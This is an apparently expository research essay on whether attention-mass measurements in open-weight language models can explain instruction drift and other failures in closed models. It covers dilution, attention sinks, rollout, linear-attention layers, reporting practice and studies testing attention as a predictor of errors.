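# Using attention measurements from open-weight models to explain the behaviour of closed models

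## The inference from open models to closed ones

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read or alter what it computes along the way. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a product or an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and get text back. These closed models include the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

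Researchers often see a closed model fail in a behavioural evaluation, a test based only on the model's output for a given input. They then explain the failure with attention weights, which record how heavily each step of the computation draws on each earlier piece of text. Since they can't read those weights in the closed model, they read them in an open one. In a typical case, a closed chatbot stops obeying its instructions late in a long conversation, and an open model's attention to its instructions falls as the conversation grows. The researchers conclude that the chatbot stopped obeying because its attention to the instructions faded. That conclusion can be false even if both observations are true.

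### What an API returns

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. Users see only the chosen tokens. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the reply and of a limited number of the likeliest alternatives at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). These distinguish a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 from a "yes" with a probability of 0.99, which look identical as text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that some model families, including Claude and GPT-5, return no log-probabilities. Users may also see only an edited form of the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. For example, the Claude API can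 return a summary of it, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation.

Professional outside evaluators also often get only black-box access, which means they can send queries and observe outputs, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some of the hidden activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes). White-box access opens everything, including the ability to retrain the model. One reason for developers to limit access is that log-probabilities alone can help an outsider reverse-engineer a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

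So outsiders do their attention research on open models, which are now widely used. Business Standard (2026), citing data from Mozilla, reported that by June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were all open-weight. On a similar gateway run by the company Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which cautions that one gateway is not the whole market. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

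Anyone who runs an open model can measure its attention directly. Outsiders can only infer how attention behaves in closed models, which still include the most capable ones. The open models in attention studies are seldom the most heavily used, and they tend to be small and a few years old, because small models are easier to analyse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, observed that the vast majority of research into the mechanisms inside networks had covered three model families, one of them for images. It said it was a somewhat open question how far the conclusions of that research apply to other models.

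### How attention weights arise

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each update them in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are the only parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another.

Take a single head and the token at position *t*, with vector *h<sub>t</sub>*. The head multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get a query, *q<sub>t</sub>*. It multiplies the vector of every token up to and including *t* by a second learned matrix to get keys, *k<sub>1</sub>* to *k<sub>t</sub>*. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that token, and the head divides the score by the square root of *d*, the length of these query and key vectors, to keep it in a manageable range.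 A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

This is the attention weight that the head gives to token *j* when it processes token *t*. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights on all the tokens add up to 1. A third learned matrix, *W<sub>v</sub>*, turns each token's vector into a value vector, which holds the content that the head can pass on. The head's output is the weighted sum of these:

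$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j} \, W_v h_j$$

The network multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds it to the vector at position *t*, which the next layer takes as input. An attention weight therefore sets how much of a value vector enters the sum, but it doesn't show what the value vector contains or what later layers do with the result.

Attention mass is the total weight on a stretch of text. For a system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, with |*s*| tokens at the start of the context, it is

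$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

and for any other span the sum simply runs over the tokens of that span. Each head in each layer has its own π(*t*), with a new value at every token.

Because attention weights must add up to 1, the mass on the instructions can fall even when nothing about them has changed, an effect called attention dilution. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the mass on the first two is 0.91. If a fourth token with a score of 2 is added and the other scores stay the same, the mass on the first two drops to 0.55. In the extreme case where a head spreads its attention evenly, the mass on a prompt equals its share of the context, so a prompt of 100 tokens gets 0.2 when the context has 500 tokens and 0.1 when it has 1,000.

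### Instruction drift, 2024

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of the whole inference. It tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts over a long conversation. The models are long out of date and the numbers are now only of historical interest, but later researchers still build on the study's design and explanation.

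The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under a different system prompt. In each round, both copies sent one message. At every round the researchers went back, replaced the partner's latest message with a fixed probe question, and had the tested copy answer it. A few lines of Python scored the answer between 0 and 1. For example, the probe for the system prompt "Always reply in French" asked what one does in London as a tourist, and the score was the probability, according to a language-detection library, that the reply was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, characters to play, answer formats, facts to remember and languages to speak. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts.

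The score of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters and extra training for conversation, fell over successive rounds. Li and colleagues call this instruction drift. More surprisingly, its replies came to match the *partner's* system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The team then repeated the test through OpenAI's API on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a closed model. GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions better than the Llama model did, but still showed a 10% drop.

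To find out why, they measured attention, but switched to LLaMA2-7B, a model a tenth the size. The plot in the paper comes from just one of its 1,024 attention heads, the 11th in the 24th layer. Over 12 conversations, they tracked π(*t*), the attention mass on the system prompt, token by token. It stayed almost level while the chatbot was writing a reply, but fell sharply between turns.

Even dilution would not produce that staircase. If attention were spread evenly, the system prompt's share would shrink smoothly with every new token, whoever had written it. Li and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for the difference. They proved that, in a simplified transformer without the layers' other components, if the system prompt's vectors point in a narrow range of directions, the tokens the model generates stay close to that range. A user's text can fall outside the range and widen it.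 Their cleanest result about users assumes random vectors, and guarantees that the range covers the whole space once there are somewhat more than four user tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that means over 16,000 tokens, four times what the model can take in. They concede that real messages are not random. The theory also describes the directions of token vectors rather than attention weights, and the link between the two rests on intuition. It therefore makes the staircase plausible but does not explain it.

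The researchers wrote that they had observed "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention, and they proposed a causal link as a hypothesis. They then tested it with split-softmax, a method that forcibly increases attention to the system prompt.

However, the drift and attention measurements come from different models. The drift measurements come from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and GPT-3.5, while the attention measurements come from a 7-billion-parameter model that, going by its name, had no chat training. Chat training is known to affect attention, because the paper's own appendix compares LLaMA2-7B with its chat version and finds that the chat version gives the system prompt a larger share of attention. The team could have measured attention in the 70B model, which was also open, and they ran split-softmax on it, a method that rewrites attention weights. Nobody outside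 OpenAI could have made the same measurement on GPT-3.5. The abstract reports drift in "popular models like LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5" and then an analysis suggesting that attention decay plays a role, without mentioning that the analysis covered neither model.

### What came after

Papers still treat falling attention as a sign that a model is losing track of its instructions. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the average attention weight on the prompt in the last layer as one of its signs that a model is losing track of its task. *HIPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to prioritise system prompts over users' requests, tracks the attention mass on the system prompt, which it calls SysMass, but notes that attention weights do not strictly prove causation.

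In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave the same model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors remained. In trained models, the gap shrank roughly as the length of the passage raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7. With an exponent of −0.6, a passage ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the gap. These experiments used small open models such as Pythia-160m, and the passages had no dialogue turns. Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues that weakening attention is the cause, but attributes the weakening to the growth of the context rather than to any pattern of dialogue.

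That result is in tension with the flat stretches in the 2024 plot. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since one concerns the attention of a single head and the other the state of the network after whole layers. But the need for this distinction casts some doubt on attention mass, which is supposed to represent the prompt's influence. Xiang calls attention weights an unreliable proxy for information flow, partly because some tokens receive a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt.

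The behaviour to be explained is also more complicated than obedience steadily worsening as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked models through rewriting tasks and τ-bench, a benchmark of realistic multi-turn tasks, and found that drift settled at a stable level, which reminders could shift. This plateau alone isn't evidence against attention as the cause, because a share of attention that shrinks in inverse proportion to context length also flattens out.

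### The links of the inference

A mechanistic finding is a claim about which internal parts or computations of a model produce a behaviour. Six things must be true for such a finding to carry over from an open model that researchers have measured (the surrogate) to a closed model they want to explain (the target).

1. The attention measure captures something real about how the surrogate uses the text. This can hold while the measure has no bearing on errors, since a model may need very little attention on an instruction in order to follow it.
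2. The measure predicts failure in the surrogate. It may do so without causing anything: a longer conversation lowers the mass on the instructions, and it also supplies more text for the model to imitate.
3. Low attention causes the failure in the surrogate. A cause that is real in one model can still be a quirk of that model's size or training.
4. The same holds in other open models. They may agree because they share designs and training data with each other, and a closed model need not share either.
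5. The target resembles the open models in the respect that matters. Even so, its failures in use may come from somewhere else, for instance from software that replaces old messages with a summary before the model receives them.
6. The target's own behaviour fits this explanation better than its rivals. Only the target can supply this evidence, and good agreement among open models is no substitute for it.

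Success further down the list can't make up for a failure near the top. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns agree closely across open models but bear almost no relation to which sentences change a model's answer when removed. A researcher who checked only whether the attention result repeats across models would have found that it does, but learned very little about why any of them fail. Sharkey and colleagues likewise warn that attention patterns can often mislead.

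In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues showed one head whose attention to the system prompt falls between turns. They did not plot drift against attention within any single model, so the claim that low attention predicts failure rests on two declining curves from two different models. They did use split-softmax to test causation in the 70B LLaMA2 model. They measured attention only in the LLaMA2 family, and for GPT-3.5 they had the 10% drop but no internal measurements.

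## Measuring attention mass

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 values of attention mass on its system prompt at every token, or about two million values over a conversation of 2,000 tokens. To turn them into a curve or a score, researchers have to choose which tokens, text and heads to include, how to combine the heads, and what to compare the result with. Depending on these choices, the same run can show a steep decline or a nearly flat line.

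### Which token, and which text

Researchers who study how a model starts its answer usually measure the attention from the last token of the prompt, since the model predicts the first token of its reply there. *HIPO* does this, as does Liu (2026) in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text, asked for the code at the end, and measured the attention from the last token of the question to the hidden sentence. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* instead measures attention at every token the model generates, while Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, use only the last generated token.

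Attention measured at the last token of the prompt covers only the start of an answer. Liu scored the probability of the whole four-digit code, three to five tokens depending on the model, but measured attention only before the first of them. The model may also use the relevant passage before it reaches the last token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) studied two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that when several similar passages compete, the model uses the one that is present when it processes the key word of the question. A passage that arrived after that word had no effect until the model processed the question again. Some of the information may therefore have moved into the vectors of the question's own tokens before the last token, and measuring attention mass on the passage at the last token would miss it.

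Summing attention over a whole system prompt also hides which parts receive it. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) plotted the running total of attention along an instruction of about 1,850 tokens. In the three layers plotted, the total grew mainly over the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, and hardly at all over the criteria in between. A sum over a single rule is therefore more useful for studying why a model ignored that rule.

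Shbita and colleagues at IBM trained a model to obey only the instruction that a special block in the prompt points to, and tested it on prompts that also contained decoy instructions. Their instruction focus ratio is the attention on the right instruction divided by the attention on all the instructions. In one example, a conventionally trained model gave the right instruction 14.5% of its attention at layer 31 and two decoys 47.5% and 21.8%, so the ratio was 14.5/83.8, or about 17%. The specially trained model gave the right instruction 23.4% of its attention and the decoys little, so its ratio was 71%. The right instruction's share of total attention was therefore about 60% higher in the specially trained model, while the ratio was about four times as high.

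It is easy to lose track of denominators. The same paper reports 49.9% "leakage" (the share of attention that goes to decoy text) for the conventional model in this example, but the two decoy instructions alone add up to 69.3% in the breakdown. The two figures evidently have different denominators.

### Which heads and layers

Measuring attention at the last layer, as *Cognitive Fatigue* does, would have hidden most of the difference between Shbita and colleagues' two models. Averaged over their test prompts, the focus ratio at layer 28 was 87% for the specially trained model and 38% for the conventional one, but at the last layer it was 28% and 17%. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* reports a similar contrast between layers within one model, where the mass on a set of 20 learned prompt vectors peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and was only 0.021 in the last layer.

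Averaging over all heads and layers avoids an arbitrary choice among them, but it can hide changes in the heads that matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and uses only one of them to access a rule. That head has a mass of 0.9 on the rule, and the other 999 each have a mass of 0.05 on it without using it. The mean is about 0.051. If the conversation gets longer and the other heads drop to 0.0245, the mean halves to about 0.025, although the head that the model uses hasn't changed. If instead that head drops from 0.9 to zero and the others stay at 0.05, the model loses its only access to the rule, but the mean falls by less than 2%.

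The example is extreme, but trained models do concentrate some functions in a few heads. Oskin looked for the heads in Mistral-7B that copy from distant earlier occurrences of a word. To check that the choice was stable, Oskin picked the 16 best heads on one half of a set of novels and again on the other half. Thirteen heads were on both lists, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32.

Liu also selects heads, taking the eight that give the most attention to the hidden sentence in a short context and measuring the same eight in longer ones. This keeps heads that pay little attention to the sentence out of the average. However, heads picked for their high values in one sample tend to have lower values in the next, even if the model hasn't changed, so it's safer to pick them on separate texts, as Oskin did. The method also can't detect a head that starts attending to the hidden sentence only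 in long contexts.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values but compute their own queries, and so have their own attention weights. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) treat each query head separately, whereas Shbita and colleagues first average the heads within each group. If the groups are of equal size, this choice doesn't affect an overall mean, but it can change which head ranks highest.

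### Mean, maximum and rollout

Chlenski and colleagues compute attention in three ways. The simplest is the mean over all heads and layers. The maximum takes the largest weight that any head in any layer gives each earlier token, then adds up these values over the span. It would detect the lone head in the example above, but the total is no longer a share of attention. Ten tokens that each get a weight of 0.3 from a different head have a total of 3. The maximum also can't distinguish a head that uses the rule from one that happens to put weight on the span.

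Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to follow information through the layers. After the first layer, a token's vector already contains material from other tokens, so attention to that token in layer 10 is also indirect attention to whatever the token drew on in layers 1 to 9. Let *Ā<sup>(l)</sup>* be the table of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over heads, with one row for each processing token. Rollout multiplies these tables together:

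$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(l)} + I\right)$$

The identity matrix *I* is included because a layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The half-and-half mix is a convention and isn't measured in the model being studied.

In models that process text from left to right, rollout is strongly biased towards the start. In a context of two tokens, the first can attend only to itself. If the second splits its attention evenly, mixing with the identity leaves 0.75 of its weight on itself and 0.25 on the first. Each further layer multiplies the second token's weight on itself by 0.75, so it falls to 6% after 10 layers and 0.03% after 28, with the rest on the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that, with depth, the context of every token converges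 exponentially on the first token, regardless of the text. System prompts sit at the start of the context, so rollout will tend to overstate their influence.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) describes a corrected rollout that, averaged over many texts, closely matches how much the output changes when researchers blank out a token. The match is much closer than with the fixed-mix version, but the method is meant for studying general position bias, not explaining a single answer. The methods aren't interchangeable, since Chlenski and colleagues found almost no correlation between rollout and the mean or the maximum.

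### Dilution and the baseline

An attention mass of 0.1 means little without something to compare it with. One baseline is uniform attention, which gives a span its share of the context, |*s*|/*t*, where *t* must count every visible token. Dangal and Shakya found that the average weight on the token exactly 80 places back was between about 0.001 and 0.002 in several small models, and compared this with a uniform share of 1/80, or 0.0125. But a token can attend to everything before it, not just the last 80 tokens, and their texts were up to 512 tokens long. The uniform share is about 0.004 halfway through a 512-token text and 0.002 at the end, so much of the apparent shortfall comes from setting the baseline too high.

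The other common baseline is the same span in a short context. In Liu's experiments on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the mass on the hidden sentence was 0.51 to 0.77 when the sentence appeared alone, and fell to 0.17 to 0.31 among competing statements. This comparison cancels out a head's fixed attention patterns but includes the effect of dilution.

To see how large that effect can be, take a system prompt with 100 tokens of rules, each of which has a score 3 higher than that of every other token, before softmax. With *N* other tokens, the mass on the rules is

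$$\pi = \frac{100\,e^{3}}{100\,e^{3} + N}$$

To hold the mass at some level π, the gap between the scores has to be

$$g = \ln\left(\frac{N}{100} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

| Other tokens | Mass with a gap of 3 | Gap needed for a mass of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 7.6 |

Every tenfold increase in the other text raises the required gap by ln 10, or about 2.3. If the head's query and key vectors have 128 numbers each, the head divides their dot products by the square root of 128, so the dot product for each rule token has to rise by about 26 relative to those for the other tokens.

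Trained heads can produce gaps of this size. Xiang proves that the mass on a span can't exceed |*s*|*e*<sup>Δ</sup>/*t*, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a token's query produces. In an untrained Pythia-160m, the median Δ was about 2, so the limit soon restricts the mass as the context grows. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in the first three layers, partly because of the sinks discussed below. Since *e*<sup>17</sup> is about 24 million, the limit doesn't restrict the mass there at any length the model can handle. Softmax therefore doesn't force a trained head to put little mass on a prompt, and whether a head does so has to be measured.

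Xiang found that attention to the prompt in the first layer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, up to 2,048 tokens, but swung about 30% above and below that trend. Over one doubling of the length it fell much faster than 1/*t*, and over another it fell less than half as fast. A study that compared just two lengths could therefore badly misjudge the trend.

A token can lose more weight to a few tokens with similar scores than to a lot of filler. Suppose a token scores 10 above the filler. Among 1,000 filler tokens, its weight is 0.96. Adding one token with an equal score cuts that to 0.49, as would adding about 22,000 filler tokens. This is why Liu compared contexts of equal length, with the hidden sentence in the same place, and changed only the content of the surrounding text. If a long conversation contains competing instructions and the short baseline doesn't,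 a fall in mass can't be attributed to length.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 at every token, even when no earlier token is useful. Most trained models put the unneeded weight on a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a large attention mass but contributes little to the task. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

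Attention weight on the sink adds little to a head's output because the sink's value vector is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. The sink therefore scales the head's output up or down. If it takes 0.6 of a head's attention and the system prompt takes 0.2, the prompt has half of the weight outside the sink. If the sink then rises to 0.8 and everything else shrinks in proportion, the mass on the prompt halves to 0.1, but the prompt still has half of the weight outside the sink.

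There are two reasonable ways to measure attention mass. Raw mass shows how much the prompt adds to the head's output. Renormalised mass, which divides raw mass by one minus the weight on the sinks, shows how the head's remaining attention is distributed. The two can change differently, so readers of a paper that reports only one can't tell whether attention moved to other text or to the sinks.

In the largest census of attention sinks, Oskin measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 59.8% of the raw attention mass overall. The share was 84% in layer 2 and less than 40% in layers 0 and 13. To test whether heads were using the sinks' content, Oskin spread a head's sink mass evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off. Attention to the sinks therefore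 keeps a head from adding noise rather than reading the sinks' content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in the deeper layers, the heads that gave the most attention to the first token mattered least when removed.

Only about 40% of the attention mass was left for other text, and half of that went to the token being processed and the 64 nearest tokens. Content words further back got 18% of that 40%, or about 7% of the total. In a long conversation, instructions at the start have to split a similarly small share with other distant content words.

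The figure of 60% depends on what counts as a sink, and Oskin's definition is broad. It includes the first 64 positions in the passage, all newlines, and any token with more than 5% of the passage's attention. That's sensible for novels, but in a chatbot's context the first 64 positions may hold the whole system prompt, and a token with more than 5% of the attention could be the rule the researchers are looking for.

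Leaving the sink in also causes problems, because the first token usually falls within the span that researchers sum over. The formula for π(*t*) in the previous section, for example, starts at token 1. If the first token has a weight of 0.5 and the instructions have 0.05, the mass on the "system prompt" is 0.55, and halving the attention on the instructions would lower that total by less than 5%. A single sink can also distort measurements of attention by distance. Dangal and Shakya found that the average weight in Llama-3.2-1B fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times its value at five. Their sampling had landed on the first token at that distance, so they had to drop the point.

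Some newer models handle the surplus differently. *Attention Drift* (2026) describes a learned term in the softmax denominator of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss that lets a head attend to nothing. The head's weights on real tokens can therefore add up to less than 1, so a raw mass of 0.1 in gpt-oss is not the same quantity as 0.1 in Llama. Such a term doesn't always remove the ordinary sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that with one in place, the first token still acted as a sink in several heads.

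### Attention weight and the flow of information

Even when corrected for sinks, attention mass on a prompt covers only one of the routes by which the prompt can affect later text. Xiang's theoretical paper of October 2026 separates these routes by comparing two prompts followed by the same passage. At each attention layer, Xiang splits the difference that remains between the model's internal vectors into a direct part, from attention to the prompt's own tokens, and a relay part, from attention to later tokens that have already absorbed information about the prompt. Attention mass on the prompt does not include the relay part.

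There was almost no relay in the first layer, because the later tokens hadn't yet absorbed anything. From the second layer on, relay made up 41% to 56% of the late difference in the trained Pythia-160m. These shares are rough because the two parts partly cancel out, and Xiang trusts only their sum.

Xiang also checked whether attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded. It did so only early in training, from about step 512 to step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the attention weights didn't capture the relay, and afterwards attention sinks dominated them. Weighting the attention by the value vectors didn't solve the problem. Xiang tested one small model without chat training, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the reason for the mismatch applies to any transformer with more than one layer.

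A prompt can also influence later output through the text the model has already generated. Xiang let models write freely after prompts in two languages, and trained a simple classifier to predict which prompt a piece of text came from. After 512 tokens, using a window of only eight generated tokens, the classifier was right 84% of the time for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% by chance. A chatbot told to answer in French may keep doing so mainly because its earlier answers are in French, in which case its attention to the instruction could fall a long way without any visible effect.

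### Models with other kinds of layer

All of this assumes that every layer computes softmax attention over the whole context, which is no longer true of some leading open models. In Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention and only 24 use softmax attention over the full context, according to Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

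A linear-attention layer doesn't look back at earlier tokens one by one. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, called a recurrent state, and updates it at each token. In the simple version that Rizwan and colleagues trained, leaving out a final gate, the state *S<sub>t</sub>* and the output *o<sub>t</sub>* are

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

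Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how fast each part of the state fades. One can expand the formula and work out how much each earlier value vector contributes to the output:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} c_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad c_{t,j} = \sum_m q_{t,m}\, k_{j,m} \prod_{i=j+1}^{t} a_{i,m}$$

The coefficients *c<sub>t,j</sub>* are somewhat like attention weights, but they can be negative and don't add up to 1, so their sum over the system prompt can't be read as a share of attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar derived "hidden attention" for Mamba, a recurrent design. Each layer has 4,096 channels, each with its own table of coefficients, so the study samples 200 channels per layer and counts those in which the first token's average coefficient exceeds a threshold. The count depends on the threshold and can't be put on the same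 scale as softmax mass.

Rizwan and colleagues measure sink mass only in the softmax layers, which make up about a quarter of Kimi K3's layers. By the time a token reaches a softmax layer, linear layers have already mixed information from earlier text into its vector. A softmax layer could therefore get information about the system prompt from recent tokens while giving the prompt itself almost no weight. Kimi K3's softmax layers also have gates that can scale down a head's output after it has computed its attention, so a large attention mass may have very little effect.

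Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Once the prompt is outside the window, its attention mass in those layers is zero by design, so the average over all layers drops regardless of what the instructions are. Outsiders may not know which layers of a closed model, if any, use a sliding window. Without that information, they can't tell what a measurement of attention mass would cover.

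### What to report

To let others reproduce a figure for attention mass, researchers need to state:

- the exact model and version, whether it had chat training, and which of its layers the figure covers;
- the full input after formatting, including hidden template tokens, with the positions where the measured span starts and ends;
- the tokens at which they measured attention, and whether the model wrote the preceding text or the researchers supplied it;
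- the heads and layers, how they selected them and on which texts, and how they treated heads that share keys and values;
- the order of the calculation, since taking the maximum over heads and then summing over tokens gives a different answer from doing it the other way round;
- which tokens they counted as sinks, and the mass both with and without them;
- the baseline, including the number of visible tokens and what the surrounding text contained.

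Publishing the mass for each head, layer and token before any averaging, along with the weight on each sink, helps even more. Readers can then take the mean, select heads or renormalise for themselves. Rollout and the token-by-token maximum need the individual attention weights, which take up far more space, so the code and exact inputs have to suffice for those measures.

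## Checking whether attention mass predicts failure in the measured model

To test whether attention mass is related to errors, researchers have to record attention and outcome on the same trials of the same model, then check whether the trials with low mass are the ones that fail. Measuring the mass alone, however carefully, doesn't show this. Li and colleagues did not run this test in 2024, but several studies did in 2026, and they disagree even about whether a failing model attends too little or too much.

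### Attention and outcome on the same trials

Two averages that both fall as the context grows will always look related. Suppose a model's average attention mass on its instructions is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at four context lengths, and its success rate is 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%. The averages are perfectly correlated, but they would be even if high-mass and low-mass trials failed equally often at every length. Attention mass would then not help predict which trials fail at a given length.

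Researchers also have to measure attention in the trials that succeed. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". In the first version of the paper, Rana reported that in 87.5% of failures the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not", and concluded that naming the word primes the model to say it, but gave no figure for successes. In the corrected version, Rana reports the same pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, and rejects it as a mechanism of failure.

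### Simpler predictors

Attention is only worth including in an explanation of a closed model if it predicts failure better than things outsiders can observe. In Rana's experiment, one such predictor was the probability that the model would give the forbidden answer without the rule. The model broke the rule in 5.4% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 43.9% when it was above 0.8. Anyone can estimate this probability by removing the rule and sampling answers.

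For prompts with many instructions, the number of instructions alone is a good predictor of the share that a model follows. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that a logistic regression with this single input predicts the share to within about 10%, even for combinations of instructions that it was not fitted on.

Prompt length and answer length should also be on the list. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tests both alongside an attention-based predictor of correct answers. It reports AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, prompt length had an AUROC of 0.44 and answer length 0.36. Reversing the ranking by answer length raises its AUROC to 0.64, so an attention measure for that task has to beat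 0.64.

### A retrieval test with 126,473 trials

Liu's study of November 2026, which hid a sentence with a secret code in other text, is a much larger test of this kind. On every trial, Liu recorded both the attention mass on the hidden sentence, *a*\*, and the probability that the model gave to the right code. The loss on a trial compares this probability, *p*, with the one the model gave when the context contained only the sentence and the question:

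$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p}$$

A loss of 0.69 means the surrounding text halved the probability of the right code, and a loss of 2.3 means the text cut it to a tenth. Liu then fitted straight lines to see how much of the variation in loss each predictor could explain. For attention, the predictor was ln(1/*a*\*), which rises as the mass falls. If the probability of the right code were proportional to the mass, the slope of this line would be 1.

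| Model | Trials | Variance in loss explained by ln(1/*a*\*) | Variance explained by log length | Slope on ln(1/*a*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

These fits cover contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%.

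Length varied only fourfold within each of these fits, so it had little chance of doing well. Liu's better evidence against length comes from changing the filler. When the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was statements in the same format as the hidden one, its accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. Three of the other four models also stayed accurate with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B already lost some accuracy at 2,048.

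Most of the loss came from rivals, statements that gave a different code for the same noun. Depending on the model, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 without a rival in the context and 1.38 to 3.24 with at least one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the loss was 1.37 with one rival, 2.24 with two, and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about other nouns had little effect, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the variance.

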